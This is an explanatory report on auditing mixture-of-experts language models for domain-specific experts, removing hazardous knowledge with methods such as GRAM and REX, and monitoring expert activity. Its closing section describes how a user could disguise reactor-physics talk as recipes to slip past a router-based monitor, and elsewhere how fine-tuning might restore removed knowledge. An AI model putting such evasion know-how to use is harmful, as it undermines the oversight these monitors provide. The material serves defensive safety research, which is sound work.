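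The audit used general Wikipedia text, so it didn't test whether an expert that is used more on physics than on other subjects is also more important for physics. This difference in usage could predict importance even if overall usage doesn't.

### Damage that an average can hide

The average effect of an ablation can hide serious damage to the model's predictions of a few tokens. The table breaks down the rise in loss, in nats, when Engmann and colleagues removed seven of OLMoE's eight active experts from a layer. A rise of 0.69 nats halves the probability of the correct token.

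| Layer | Average rise | Median rise | Rise exceeded on 5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth | 0.083 | 0.012 | 0.709 |
| Last | 0.431 | below 0.02 | 2.633 |

In the tenth layer, most tokens were barely affected, but for one token in 20 the probability of the correct answer fell by about half or more. In the last layer, that probability fell by a factor of at least 14 for one token in 20.

Physics knowledge may matter for only a minority of tokens. In "The particle that carries the strong force is the gluon", the model needs little physics to predict "the" or "is", but a lot to predict "gluon". If an auditor averages the loss over the whole sentence, an expert that is essential for that one word may seem dispensable. It is better to score separately the words that depend on physics.

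### Single experts with large effects

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* found large effects from removing a single expert, but in an unusual model. Removing one expert changed the model's prediction by up to 0.468 nats for a medical prompt and 0.289 nats for a prompt about time, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the quantity $D$ in the specialization score. The model has only 76–84 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of eight layers, and each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction.

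They also blocked experts whose outputs promote a particular category of words, using prompts chosen to suit that category. The table shows how the probability of those words changed.

| Category of words | Labelled expert blocked | Random expert blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Geography | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% | 0.0% |

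The labels for numbers and connectives may have been right. According to the researchers, the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts, so blocking them could change almost nothing. An auditor should therefore confirm that an expert was active before drawing conclusions from an ablation that had no effect.

The same fact weakens the comparison with random experts. A token passes through about a dozen of the 1,024 experts in a layer, so a random expert would usually have been inactive anyway. Removing a different expert that is about equally active on the same prompts would be a fairer comparison.

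In a more precise test, the researchers kept the geography expert in place and replaced its output vector. The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8% on relevant prompts and didn't change on control prompts. This is good evidence that the expert matters for geographic words, though a full-sized expert with hundreds of neurons could have many other uses.

### Experts chosen by routing or by effect

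Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, compared experts that a domain uses often with experts that strongly affect the answers. They score the former, which they call domain experts, with

$$S_i=(1-H_i)\,A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is how often the expert is active on the domain. $H_i$ is the average of $-p\log p$, where $p$ is the expert's share of the routing weight, and serves as a measure of the router's uncertainty. The formula contains nothing about other domains, so an expert that is active on all text can score high on each of them. An auditor would have to compare the scores across domains to find a real preference.

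Hu and colleagues identified what they call driver experts by slightly changing the router's logits and finding the experts whose logit changes most affected the model's predictions. They then weakened each group of experts on grade-school mathematics problems by multiplying the group's logits by a factor below 1, such as 0.8. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
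|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 80.1 | 78.1 | 75.2 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 84.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 81.2 | 80.4 | 75.0 |

On mathematics, the experts chosen by their effect (driver experts) mattered more than those chosen by routing (domain experts). But on MMLU, weakening DeepSeek-MoE's domain experts lowered its score by 2.1 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 for its driver experts.

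These results show that the selected experts influence the answers, but not that they are specific to mathematics. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen experts, and they don't say how weakening the mathematics experts affected other subjects. The intervention is also imprecise, because multiplying a negative logit by 0.8 raises it.

Some of the mathematics figures need checking because they may contain a copying error. In all three models, strengthening the domain experts gave the same accuracy, to four digits, as strengthening the driver experts, although weakening the two groups gave different accuracies.

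### Why experts must be removed in groups

Experts can compensate for each other. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of physics questions correctly, and experts A and B can each supply most of the necessary facts. The model scores 94% if only A or only B is removed, but 30% if both are. Ablating each expert separately would make both look unimportant, though removing them together lowers the score by 65 percentage points.

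Testing every combination of candidates is impractical. In OLMoE, roughly 180 experts might be enriched for one domain, and they form more than 16,000 pairs. Removing the whole group first is easier. If the answers get worse, the auditor can put experts back one at a time to see which ones restore answer quality.

Removing many experts can also damage the model in general, so the auditor needs control groups of the same size. As with single experts, the control group should ideally be about as active on physics as the group under test. Otherwise, a larger effect from removing the tested group may only show that the model was using those experts more.

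Wang and colleagues describe a related test that DeepSeek's researchers use to compare whole models. If a model gets much worse when its top experts are removed, the DeepSeek researchers take this as a sign that its experts duplicate less of each other's work.

Zhou and colleagues found considerable redundancy within experts too. When they removed the quarter of routed neurons that contributed least across eleven domains, six models kept an average of 91% to 98% of their performance without retraining. When they removed half, the average fell to 61% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 66% for GLM-4.7-Flash, but stayed between 83% and 88% for the other four.

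### Locating a fact by asking in many languages

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* describes a way to find a group of experts for a single fact. It uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. For each question, the researchers took these steps:

1. They asked the question in 12 to 42 languages and averaged each expert's routing weight over the prompt and the answer.
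2. They subtracted the expert's average for that language, so that an expert for Bengali grammar, for example, would not stand out.
3. They excluded the first and last few layers, along with experts that were among the most heavily used for many questions.
4. They kept the experts whose weights were significantly higher when the model answered correctly, provided that the difference also exceeded a minimum size.
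5. They switched off all the remaining experts, up to 25, and asked the question again in every language.

On average, this removed about 20 of the 5,760 routed experts in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong.

| Experts removed | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for this question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Chosen for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
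| Random group of the same size | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Removing experts chosen for a different question is an especially useful comparison, because it would have done far more damage if the method had found experts for answering factual questions in general. The control is imperfect, since the experts chosen for one question may have been inactive on another.

Most of the chosen experts were unique to one question, and they were spread over many layers. If facts about physics are as scattered as the facts in this study, an auditor who removed a few supposed physics experts would disrupt some of those facts and leave many others intact. An auditor could check whether they are that scattered by using the same method on translated physics questions.

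This method can't be applied to facts that a model knows in every language, and the ablations were markedly less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Basic physics, such as the charge of an electron, may well fall into that group. The researchers also point out that an expert may perform a step in recalling a fact without storing it. Raising the chosen experts' logits instead of lowering them didn't improve the answers, so these experts may be necessary for recalling a fact but not sufficient.

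About half of the correct answers in GLM-4.5-Air and nearly two-thirds of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B survived the ablation. The researchers suspect that the model sometimes reached the answer by another path. They cite as evidence that the ablation also made 3.9% and 3.4% of wrong answers correct, compared with about 2% from ordinary variation between runs. Ablating random groups produced nearly the same gains. This suggests that changing the routing can open another path to an answer, but it doesn't show how many surviving answers depended on one.

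### Damage to other subjects

A physics expert should matter much more for physics than for anything else. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this selectivity in Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. They used routing preferences to choose groups of 16 experts for three languages and for mathematics, code and general knowledge. They fixed the groups before removing any experts, to avoid adjusting them to fit the results.

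A group passed if removing it damaged its own subject by over two standard deviations more than removing random groups did on average, and damaged no related subject more than a third as much as its own. The table gives the increase in loss in nats.

| Group | Own subject | Threshold from random groups | Largest increase elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
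| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | 0.19 | not given |

Arabic, Spanish and mathematics passed on these figures, but Spanish passed by only 0.002. When the researchers accounted for statistical uncertainty, only Arabic passed. Arabic may have passed largely because it has a distinctive script and vocabulary, which physics lacks.

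The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. The group looked fairly selective when measured by the likelihood of correct solutions, but less selective when measured by the model's own answers. Removing it lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and 11 points on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The mathematics test had only 25 questions, so 16 points is four answers. An auditor of a physics expert should still use both measures, because solving a problem may require reasoning that predicting a given solution does not.

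The way Salomone and colleagues defined the groups may be flawed. They seem to have chosen 16 expert numbers and removed the experts with those numbers from every layer. Because each layer has its own experts, this would mix specialized experts with unrelated ones. Choosing the experts separately in each layer might reveal more selective groups.

Heavy use was a poor guide to importance here too. Removing up to 32 of the experts most shared across subjects lowered accuracy on MMLU-Pro by only about 11 points. A standing committee may therefore receive much of the routing mass and still be replaceable.

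Shared neurons help explain why clean separation is rare. Zhou and colleagues compared nine groups and found that only 28% to 40% of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. Removing a whole expert will usually remove some shared neurons. An auditor could instead remove only the neurons that matter for physics but not for the comparison subjects, and see whether this does less damage elsewhere.

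### Testing whether the knowledge comes back

A model that fails physics questions after an auditor removes some of its experts may still contain the answers in parameters it no longer uses effectively. The auditor can check by briefly fine-tuning the altered model on a small set of physics questions, then testing it on facts that those questions neither contain nor imply. If the model recovers those facts too, much of the knowledge probably survived outside the removed experts.

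Some improvement may come from practice with the question format. Ideally, the auditor would give the same training to a similar model that never learned physics. If the altered model improves much faster, it must have retained something useful. For an emergent physics expert, such a model usually doesn't exist, so a quick recovery is harder to interpret. Roland and colleagues use fine-tuning to test how well deleting an assigned module removes its knowledge. Jin and colleagues compare removing their new experts in REX with removing random ones.

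| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base rate | The expert is unusually active on physics | Notation, vocabulary or format may explain the preference |
| Matched styles | The preference remains when the style is similar | The model may not need the expert |
| Ablation of one expert | Physics answers get worse without it | The expert may also serve other subjects; no effect may mean that others compensated |
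| Ablation of a group | The model can't readily replace the group | The group may help recall knowledge stored elsewhere |
| Selectivity | Physics suffers much more than other subjects | Some physics knowledge may lie outside the group |
| Brief fine-tuning | The removed knowledge doesn't return easily | Longer training or different questions might recover it |

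## Training an expert to hold one domain

Researchers haven't found an expert that became active almost only on physics through ordinary training, but a developer can try to make one. The developer labels the physics texts in the training data and controls which parameters learn from them. If most of that learning happens in one module, most of what the texts teach should be stored there. Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, builds such modules into a model from the start of training. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, adds new experts to an MoE model that already has the knowledge.

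### An expert for each labelled source

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest version in *DEMIX Layers*. They replaced every feed-forward network in a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, every token of a document went to the expert for that document's source, so the model needed neither a learned router nor load balancing.

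Each expert predicted text from its own source better than the other seven did. When the researchers disabled the medical expert in their smallest model, perplexity on medical papers rose from 12.4 to 18.6. A model that had never trained on medical papers scored 21.9. Most of the medical learning was therefore in the expert, but some was in the attention layers and token embeddings, which were trained on every source. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten its domain.

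For text without a label, the model can work out which experts to use from how well each one has predicted the text so far. By Bayes' rule, the weight of expert $j$ is

$$p(j\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x\mid j)\,p(j),$$

where $p(x\mid j)$ is the probability that the model gives the text when it uses that expert. If a physics expert and a recipe expert start out equally likely, and the physics expert has made the text nine times as probable, it gets a weight of 90%. This gives an expert's activity a clear meaning that the weights of a learned router lack. It can still mislead an auditor when the text belongs to none of the labelled sources. Computer code from GitHub, for example, went mainly to the expert for general web pages.

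The design also needs plenty of text for every expert. Roland and colleagues later tested it on children's stories and found that it did very badly when a few topics had little text, because each expert had to learn ordinary English from its own share of the text.

### Controlling where a model learns

After a model makes a prediction, training computes a gradient for each parameter, which describes how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply some of these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. If $a$ is the output of a layer and $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

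$$m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a),$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals $a$, so the mask doesn't affect the prediction. It only prevents the model from learning through the positions where $m$ is zero.

In one experiment, researchers let the model learn to predict the word "California" only through the first number of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number also promoted "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not applied the mask to any of these words. They call this effect absorption. It probably happens because once a region of the network has become useful for a subject, related text mostly updates the same region. The labels for a physics module would then not have to cover every physics text.

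Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer for an unwanted subject. Text labeled as being about that subject updates only the reserved parameters. Text that is clearly about something else passes through the model with those parameters set to zero, so the model learns to work without them. Text whose subject is uncertain updates all the parameters.

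Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn what a normally trained model knew. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, which disrupts a finished model's internal representations of unwanted text, needed only 13 million. However, their method slowed learning on other subjects by 6%.

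### How GRAM trains a nuclear physics module

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives each layer a large feed-forward network, the core, which is always active, and one small module for each specialist domain. In the main experiment, the core had 6,400 neurons per layer and each module had 640. The nuclear physics module ran through all 24 layers and had 49.2 million parameters, in a model of about 800 million.

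Roland and colleagues trained the model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four domains. The nuclear physics papers came from arXiv and the US Department of Energy's research repository. The general text included 160 million tokens of other arXiv papers, converted to text in the same way. The core could therefore learn features common to papers, such as citations and section headings, which reduced the benefit of learning them in the physics module. This is the same precaution as matching styles when testing an emergent expert.

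The type of batch determines which parameters are active and which ones learn.

| Batch | Active | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, and in 20% of batches one random module | Everything active |
| Nuclear physics | The core and the nuclear physics module | The module always, the shared parameters in 50% of batches |

The shared parameters are the core, the attention layers and the embeddings. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes them as frozen while the model learns from specialist text, but in this experiment about half of the physics batches updated them, so by design the core learned some of the physics.

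To measure what the model knows about a domain, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. They record the baseline's loss on the domain throughout training and fit the curve

$$L(s)=A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha},$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. They use the curve to find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the model under test. The compute ratio is that step divided by the step for the baseline's final loss. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and had already reached the tested model's loss after 6,500, the ratio is 0.65.

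This measure shows the effect of the two probabilities in the batch rules. In small models trained on children's stories, the researchers varied how often the shared parameters learned from specialist batches. The ratio on removed topics was 0.69 when the shared parameters never learned from these batches and 0.89 when they always did, so isolation was much weaker in the second case. However, the ratio on kept topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04.

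Activating random modules on some general text during training keeps the core from depending on any one configuration. When training skipped this step, the ratio on general text was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a random module was active in every general batch, the core came to rely on the modules, and removing them all lowered the ratio to 0.79.

### What the physics module adds

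The table gives the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues report for the 800-million-parameter model, first with only the virology module on and then with all four modules on. LoRA, the method they compare with GRAM, takes a frozen model trained only on general text and trains small additional matrices for each domain.

| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all on |
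|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
| Lisp code | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

With the nuclear physics module off, the model predicted nuclear physics papers as well as the baseline did after 65% of its training. With all modules on, it nearly matched the finished baseline. This comparison switches on three modules at once, but the researchers also turned up each module gradually with the others off. The ratio on the module's own domain rose steadily to about 1, while the ratio on general text hardly changed. The physics module alone therefore accounts for most of the gain.

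The ratio of 0.65 is not the share of nuclear physics that the model kept, because a paper on fission is mostly ordinary English and general scientific vocabulary, which the core learns from other text. The core probably also learns much basic physics from web pages. Lisp code has far less in common with the general text, and its ratio fell to 0.070. The module therefore covers what is specific to nuclear physics papers, and the model can use more familiar physics without it.

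Averaged over five configurations, GRAM came close to data filtering, which trains a separate model for each configuration without the unwanted text. The table also includes MaxEnt, which fine-tunes a trained model to make its predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed domain.

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed, after fine-tuning |
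|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Before fine-tuning, MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge, but a little training restores nearly all of it, so the knowledge was still in the model. Much less returns with GRAM, which suggests that deleting the modules removed most of what they had added.

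GRAM scored higher than data filtering on kept domains, but the advantage may partly come from repeated data. The physics papers appeared in its training three times as often as their share of the data would imply, to make up for a side effect of how GRAM combined updates from different batches.

### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes. They kept the virology module on, so the removed domains were nuclear physics, cybersecurity and Lisp.

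| Model size | GRAM, removed | Filtering, removed | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Filtering, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.704 | 0.665 | 1.089 | 1.051 |
| 800 million | 0.494 | 0.491 | 0.613 | 0.579 |
| 5 billion | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.448 | 0.449 |

Removal seems to work better as models grow, and GRAM stays close to filtering at every size. At 5 billion parameters, each figure comes from a single run. The fine-tuning data stayed at half a million tokens while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so an attacker with more data might recover more of what was removed.

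The ratio can also hide a risk. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even though they have fallen further behind a stronger baseline. A developer worried about a dangerous capability needs to know what the model can still do, which a compute ratio doesn't show.

All these results assume accurate labels. In a separate test of 400-million-parameter models, the researchers removed the labels from half of the data. On unlabelled text, GRAM activated and updated the core and every module. Filtering had to treat this text as general data, so its model learned from the unlabelled physics papers. The ratio on removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. After fine-tuning on the removed domains, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, so it lost some of its advantage.

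Absorption would explain GRAM's result, since unlabelled physics papers would mostly update the module that the labelled ones had already trained. Roland and colleagues have not tested this explanation directly. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier would probably miss unusual texts, such as forum posts about nuclear physics, more often than typical ones. A module trained on papers is least likely to absorb those unusual texts.

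### Auditing a module that an operator switches on

GRAM has no learned router. Once an operator switches on a module, it processes every token, so an auditor has to measure what the module contributes.

One way is to compare the model's predictions with the module on and off. For each token $x_t$, the difference in loss is

$$\Delta_t=\log\frac{p_{\text{on}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{off}}(x_t)},$$

where $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives the token in the two cases. A large positive value means that the model relied on the module to predict that word.

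Roland and colleagues did a similar analysis on a one-sentence definition of fission valleys, a term from nuclear physics. The sentence also contains "scission", the moment when a nucleus splits, and "PES", short for potential energy surface, which describes how the energy of a nucleus depends on its shape. They measured how far each token's loss rose above the baseline. With the physics module off, the loss rose strongly on "fission", "scission" and "PES" but hardly at all on the ordinary words. Turning the module on almost eliminated the rise on the three terms.

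Suppose the model gives "scission" a probability of 0.20 with the module on and 0.002 with it off, and gives "towards", an ordinary word in the same sentence, 0.30 and 0.29. The log probabilities would differ by 4.61 nats for "scission" and 0.03 for "towards". An auditor could easily see from this that predicting "scission" depends on the module.

This concentration can also explain how a ratio of 0.65 might hide large losses on a few words. If the baseline's loss fell in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$ and ended at 2.5 nats per token, its loss after 65% of training would be about 4.4%, or 0.11 nats per token, above its final value. If one token in 20 accounted for the whole increase, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.2 nats, and the probability of the correct word would fall by a factor of nine. The exponent and the final loss are invented, but real text also has many words that can be predicted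 without knowing physics.

The researchers chose the sentence to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often the effect occurs. The effect also appeared in models treated with MaxEnt, even though MaxEnt leaves the knowledge recoverable. A sharp rise on technical terms therefore shows which words depend on the switch, but it doesn't prove that the module stores the knowledge.

An auditor also shouldn't expect the module to do nothing on other text. One of the four modules, chosen at random, was active in 20% of the general batches, so each took part in about 5% of them, or roughly 800 million tokens. The nuclear physics module therefore processed far more general text than nuclear physics, which came to only about 120 million tokens, counting repetitions. Switching on all four modules lowered the ratio on general text from 0.960 to 0.902. Before treating the module's activity on a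 recipe as suspicious, an auditor would need to know how much it usually contributes to recipes.

Comparing predictions also requires running the model twice. Recording the length of the module's output would take less compute, but Roland and colleagues did not test whether that length rises on the same words.

### How REX moves knowledge into new experts

Most developers already have a trained model and can't start again with GRAM. Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory designed REX for this situation and published it in October 2026. They applied it to three MoE models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with biosecurity and cybersecurity as the target domains. They did not test it on physics, but it needs only texts about the target domain and general texts.

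REX begins by adding eight experts to every MoE layer. It counts how often the router selects each original expert on the two sets of texts and computes

$$\Delta_i=f_i^{\text{target}}-f_i^{\text{general}}.$$

It then copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router. An expert that the router selects for 40% of target tokens and 38% of general tokens has a difference of only 2 points. One selected for 12% and 1% has a difference of 11 points and is a better candidate. The formula still favours experts that the router selects often. An expert with 45% and 30% would rank above both, although the router selects it only 1.5 times as often for target tokens as for general ones, so some copies may also process many general tokens.

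The original versions of the copied experts stay in the model, but REX weakens them by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, they would compete with the copies for the same tokens. Setting them to zero would damage the model's general abilities.

The next stage trains only the routed experts and the routers. Of the experts, target text updates only the new ones and general text only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the routers. On general text, REX also sets the logits of the new experts to minus infinity, so that only the original experts process it. Since the original experts no longer learn from target text, their knowledge of it should fade.

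In four of the six combinations of model and domain, however, the researchers kept the new experts' weights fixed. The largest effect came from one of these, Qwen3.5 with biosecurity. Its new experts remained copies of old ones with a little added noise, and they learned nothing from the target text. REX made them distinctive by changing the router and weakening the original experts. An expert can therefore come to hold a domain because the rest of the model gets worse at it.

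### Training the router to use the new experts

Two additional losses teach the router where to send tokens. Let $\bar z$ be the routing mass of the new experts, averaged over the tokens and layers of a batch. The mass loss is

$$\lambda_h\max(0,\;\tau_h-\bar z)\ \text{ on target text,}\qquad \lambda_s\max(0,\;\bar z-\tau_s)\ \text{ on general text.}$$

The floor $\tau_h$ is 0.65 or 0.75, depending on the model, and the ceiling $\tau_s$ is 0.02. With a floor of 0.75 and a weight $\lambda_h$ of 6, if the new experts receive 30% of the routing mass on a biology batch, the penalty adds 6 × (0.75 − 0.30) = 2.7 to the loss. The penalty is zero once their share reaches 75%.

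An average share can be small even if the router often selects a new expert with a low weight. The rank loss deals with this on general text:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\bigr).$$

Here $s_K$ is the $K$-th highest logit among the original experts, $h_{\max}$ is the highest among the new ones, and $\delta$ is a margin of 0.1. If $s_K$ is 1.50 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.45, no new expert would be selected, but the loss is still 0.05 because the gap is 0.05 short of the margin. The router has to keep the new experts clearly below the threshold because the finished model no longer blocks them on general text.

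After this training, the new experts' share of the routing mass on biology text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. On cybersecurity text, where much less training data was available, it rose from 15–22% to 35–47%. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, eight of 264 experts are new, so an even split would give them about 3%. Unlike a GRAM module, these experts provide a routing record that an auditor can use to distinguish the target domain from other text.

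After training on biosecurity, the share of routing mass on general text reached 20.2% in Intern-S2, ten times the intended ceiling. An alarm based on routing mass would have to allow for that background. The target and general texts also came from different collections, so some of the difference between them may reflect style or source. GRAM's training data included general arXiv papers, but Jin and colleagues had no equivalent.

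### What happens when the new experts are removed

Removing the new experts tests how much the model depends on them. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The table shows Qwen3.5's scores at three stages.

| Stage | With new experts | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After relocation | 81.8% | 62.9% | 18.9 points |
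| After cleanup of the other weights | 80.8% | 32.4% | 48.4 points |
| After further fine-tuning | 81.7% | 42.8% | 38.9 points |

The 48.4-point fall depends on the cleanup between the first two stages. Right after relocation, the model still answered 62.9% of the questions without the new experts. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the feed-forward networks of three early layers. When they put the new experts back, the score recovered to 80.8%, and they conclude from this that the new experts store the knowledge.

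But the 48.4 points may include knowledge stored outside the new experts. RMU scrambles the hidden states of biology text in those early layers. Restoring the new experts lets most biology tokens bypass the altered experts there, so later layers can use knowledge that the cleanup didn't change. A researcher could test this by restoring the new experts in every layer except the three that RMU changed. Until then, the 18.9-point fall before the cleanup is the safer estimate of what the new experts provide.

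A control on Intern-S2 shows that the new experts contribute to its WMDP-Bio score. Removing them right after relocation lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from every layer left it at 78.9%, averaged over five random choices. Scores on MMLU, a general exam, were almost identical in the two cases, at 82.3% and 82.4%. The control would be stronger if the random experts had been as active on biology text as the new ones.

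The damage extended beyond dangerous knowledge to biology and health more generally. After relocation and cleanup on biosecurity, 57% to 75% of the accuracy lost on MMLU was in ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of the questions. In Intern-S2, the score on these subjects fell from 88.7% to 68.2%, while the score on all others fell only from 84.4% to 83.2%. A physics expert made in this way would probably also hold some knowledge of chemistry, engineering or mathematics, and an auditor should expect it to be active on those subjects too.

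The separation partly survived ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers with life-science material removed. Without its new experts, Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of the original model treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. For the REX result, however, the researchers kept the new experts in the model during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards. When they removed the experts first, the score rose to 63.0%. The public version doesn't include the new experts, so the 42.8% figure doesn't show how well the removal would withstand further training by someone who downloads it.

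### Designs with stricter separation or simpler experts

Neither GRAM nor REX guarantees that a domain stays in its module. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard for private data, such as the code of different teams in a company. Changing documents that a user cannot access must not change the model's output for that user at all. Each set of documents therefore trains only its own expert.

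This standard also rules out a router that has learned from all the data, because its choice of experts could reveal something about the hidden documents. Tiwari and colleagues choose experts using only information that the user is allowed to see. GRAM and REX both fail this standard, because GRAM's shared parameters learn from some specialist batches and REX's original model has already learned from all the data.

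FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to an MoE model. Data owners train their own experts separately, each alongside a frozen public model, and the developers combine them afterwards. An operator can leave out an expert if its owner withdraws permission.

Other researchers have tried to make experts easier to interpret without assigning them subjects. Monet (2024) divides each layer into 262,144 small experts so that each one can cover fewer concepts. MoE-X (2025) is trained to keep only a few neurons active in each expert, and it routes tokens to the experts predicted to have the sparsest activity. An auditor of either model would still have to find out which experts respond to physics.

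### Obstacles to a dedicated physics expert

The biggest obstacle is that physics overlaps with many other subjects. A developer has to decide whether a lesson on energy, an engineering manual or a news report about a reactor counts as physics. If the definition is narrow, the core learns much of the subject from other texts, as the ratio of 0.650 for nuclear physics suggests. If it is broad, the module learns things that ordinary conversations need, and it will be active in many of them. Anthropic also regards entangled knowledge as an unsolved problem, which affects data filtering too.

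A capable model might also work out for itself the knowledge that a removed module held. In a discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether removal would still help once models can do this. One reply was that it would at least take more computation, for example to read millions of tokens on the subject first. In an audit, such a model could solve a physics problem using a textbook in the prompt while the physics module contributed little.

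It is also unclear whether GRAM's separation would survive instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues have not tested this, and the tuning could send new physics knowledge into the core or change what the module does. REX has passed one such test, but the test used a single fine-tuning recipe and no life-science texts.

GRAM's largest model has 5 billion parameters, and the method was evaluated on predicting text rather than on answering questions or completing tasks. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so. REX has worked on larger models, but they activate only a few billion parameters per token. Neither method has yet produced an expert for physics as a whole.

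## Flagging unexpected activity

An operator who has found or trained a group of physics experts can watch for activity that doesn't fit the text. No published study appears to have tested such a monitor on the live traffic of a deployed model, for physics or any other domain. But researchers have tested several of its parts, and these suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Estimate the topic of each text from a source that doesn't depend on the router.
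2. For each topic, record how active the physics group normally is. These records form the reference distribution.
3. Score each new text by how unusual the group's activity is for that topic.
4. Choose the score that triggers a flag, using traffic that played no part in building the reference.
5. Read the flagged text and rerun it with the group switched off.

### Estimating the topic without the router

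Suppose a user disguises a conversation about reactor physics as cake recipes, and the model's physics experts become active. A monitor that inferred the topic from the routing would label the conversation as physics and raise no flag, since physics experts are normally active on physics. A separate classifier that reads only the text might label the conversation as cooking, and the physics experts' activity would then be unexpected.

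A topic estimate based on the model's hidden states has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues stress that the router is a linear map of the hidden state. If the model represents the fake recipes as physics, the router and a classifier trained on hidden states are both likely to respond to that representation, so they would agree. A better source for the estimate is a small separate language model, or the setting in which the operator offers the model, such as a cooking app.

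The separate classifier's own mistakes can look like anomalies. If 0.1% of a million requests are about physics, a classifier that misses 5% of those would label 50 ordinary physics requests as something else. The physics group would probably be active on most of them, so they could cause up to 50 false flags however carefully the operator sets the threshold. A very good classifier makes the monitor less useful, because if it detects the physics in the fake recipes, the operator can find the conversation from the text alone.

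### Building a reference for each topic

The reference needs a summary of expert use for every text. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) joins every layer's usage-frequency vector into one list, which contains 1,024 numbers for a model with 16 layers of 64 experts each.

An operator who has already chosen a physics group can score each text with a single number, such as the group's highest routing mass in any window of 50 tokens. The operator computes this score for several thousand recipes, several thousand legal documents, and so on, to get reference values for each kind of text. Prompts and answers need separate reference values because their routing can differ. It also makes sense to leave out the first token of each text, since Wang and colleagues found that its hidden state lies unusually far from those of other tokens.

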